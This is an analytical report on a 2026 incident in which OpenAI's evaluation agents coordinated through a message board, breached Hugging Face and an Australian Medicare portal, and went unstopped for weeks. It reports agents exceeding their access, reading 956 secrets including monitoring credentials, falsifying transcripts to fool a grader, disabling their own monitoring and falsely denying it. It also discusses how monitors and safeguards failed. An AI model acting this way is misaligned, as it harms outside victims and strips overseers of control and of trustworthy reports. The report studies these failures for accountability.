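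The formula assumes a constant rate of harm, which does not fit this incident because the harm to Hugging Face occurred almost entirely within a few days. At the refund agent's extra loss of $2,700 an hour, the formula would put the cost of 54 days at about $3.5 million, and of the 22 days after the June alert at about $1.4 million. A halt at any time before 9 July would have prevented all the harm to Hugging Face, so the on-call staff had 12 days from 27 June in which a pause would have been fully effective. They could not have known this from the rate of harm at the time. The halt on 19 July prevented none of the harm, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier.

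The delay on 19 July gave the agents time to extend their access. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, 5:03 on a Sunday morning in California. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They gained full control of an underlying server at 15:59, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. If OpenAI had met the two half-hour targets it has since adopted, the halt would have begun by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets or took control of the server.

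The June alert, the 5 July alert and the peak of the attack on Hugging Face also came at weekends. OpenAI does not blame the timing, but a company that tests its response only on weekdays would learn little about how it would have handled this incident. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, the day after the companies made the link. It said it had deliberately left the safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. In August it added that its training was partly responsible, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment.

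Many agents also had no legitimate way to succeed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. A tighter limit on each attempt would probably have reduced the risk, but OpenAI had allowed very long attempts because it wanted to measure the limits of what the models could do.

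OpenAI accepts that its staff could have acted sooner. Its blog post says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says that they "could have".

The company also maintains that the safeguards on its products would have caught the activity. It offers three pieces of evidence from tests after the incident:

- Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym.
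- The instructions and software around its products can make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.
- Its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

The first is weak evidence because ExploitGym asks models to attack software, and a filter that flags such work would also flag an agent that stayed within the rules. Staff would still have had to distinguish an escape from a normal test, which is the judgement that went wrong in June.

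The second is more relevant, but a large reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and it took only one to start the message board. The auto-review result is the strongest of the three because it concerns individual actions. However, OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and ran them after it knew what had happened.

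OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the agents, but the staff already had much more warning than that. The improvement would have come from the new rule that staff must pause when in doubt.

### The critics' reading

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, concentrates on the decisions in May and June. More than once, a team learned that the agents were communicating, let them continue and did not inform the people in charge. Mowshowitz calls this "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture" and criticises OpenAI for publishing none of its employees' reasoning. He also doubts that fixing this incident's faults will prevent different failures.

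OpenAI could reasonably argue that the May observation looks important only in hindsight. One agent leaving odd messages may not have stood out among a very large number of training runs, and OpenAI's account does not establish how many other oddities the team was dealing with. That argument is less convincing for 27 June, when the on-call staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing. No customers were waiting for the evaluation to finish, so a pause would have caused fairly little disruption, and the halt threshold described earlier would have justified one on much weaker evidence.

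Other critics ask whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. In February, safety experts claimed that it had not applied the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods. The agents in July reportedly worked independently for days, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) says this would seem to meet that condition.

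*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that others have asked the company to preserve documents. These investigations may reveal more about the June decision than OpenAI has published. Sabin also reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models, too, hacked real systems during testing.

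In a postmortem, a group of security chiefs recommended giving every agent a named human owner and authorising people in advance to shut agents down, according to the SANS Institute. The team involved in the incident reviewed the postmortem.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June, the same month as the ignored alert, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate data and file names, and the agent had not accessed patient records.

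OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Even if the breach happened on 30 June, that was 72 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long and complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

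The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the government did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes e-mails and texts that show delays in Canberra too. The direct harm seems to have been small, but the portal's operators could not look for other damage or close the weakness until they knew about the breach. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it found the stolen credentials. A company cannot tell a victim until it discovers what its agent has done, and the 72 days include any time OpenAI was unaware of the breach.

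### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first slowed its research. Besides pausing training for two weeks, it withdrew the research model. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, while smaller experiments continued to test its new safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems.

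OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring had covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

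This monitoring takes computing power that could otherwise go to research, and OpenAI says it is investing "significantly more" in it. METR's investigation gives a rough idea of the cost of close reading. Its researchers used about $400,000 of OpenAI's services, which the company provided free, while studying some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. That figure includes experiments and repeated analyses that a routine monitor would not need. Even at $1 per run, monitoring 50,000 runs a day would cost more than $18 million a year.

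Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to hide cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. If so, the monitors would still have had an accurate record of the agents' actions, but the attempts are a good reason to keep those logs where no agent can access them.

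OpenAI is also centralising its response to incidents. Besides the promised rules on stopping and restarting, the plan specifies which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams respond. The escalation rules address the failure in May more directly than better monitoring does, because they would have required the team that saw the message board to report it. OpenAI is building tools to stop all runs of a particular agent, task or type of work at once, which should make staff less likely to overlook a copy, as they did until 29 July.

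### Disclosure within six or twelve business days

In early September, outside researchers exposed another incident, reporting that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that, according to Reuters, the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. It also points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit the EU code's reporting categories.

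The framework followed on 16 September. Any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, give the targets:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer |

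Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. This option might have helped in the wiki incident, where at least some people at the company knew what had happened.

The targets are voluntary and might not have helped Australia. More than 50 weekdays passed between the end of June and the notification, well beyond either fixed target. But complex cases involving other organisations generally go on the slowest track, so incidents with outside victims may have no firm deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. The operator of a breached system would benefit more from a separate, shorter target for telling the victim than from a deadline for a public report.

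OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate safeguards for research and internal use. These address a gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, since the company had not extended its protections for customers' use to its own tests. OpenAI also said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, which is consistent with some reviews now leading to delays.

### Evidence from later incidents

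The number of incidents OpenAI has disclosed since August is a poor measure of whether the changes work. The earliest of the six cases it published with the new framework dated from October 2025. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Those incidents happened before the changes, and their publication suggests that OpenAI had become better at finding old incidents or more willing to disclose them.

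On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are less reassuring because some agents could still interfere with their monitoring months after OpenAI had promised stronger and more independent controls.

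Training had not kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its authority, but OpenAI found this in testing before release, and managers shelved the model. They made that decision ahead of a planned launch, whereas on-call staff have only 30 minutes to judge a severe alert. The best evidence on whether the 30-minute rule works would be a record of every severe alert since August, including false ones, with the time at which staff paused the run or their reason for letting it continue.
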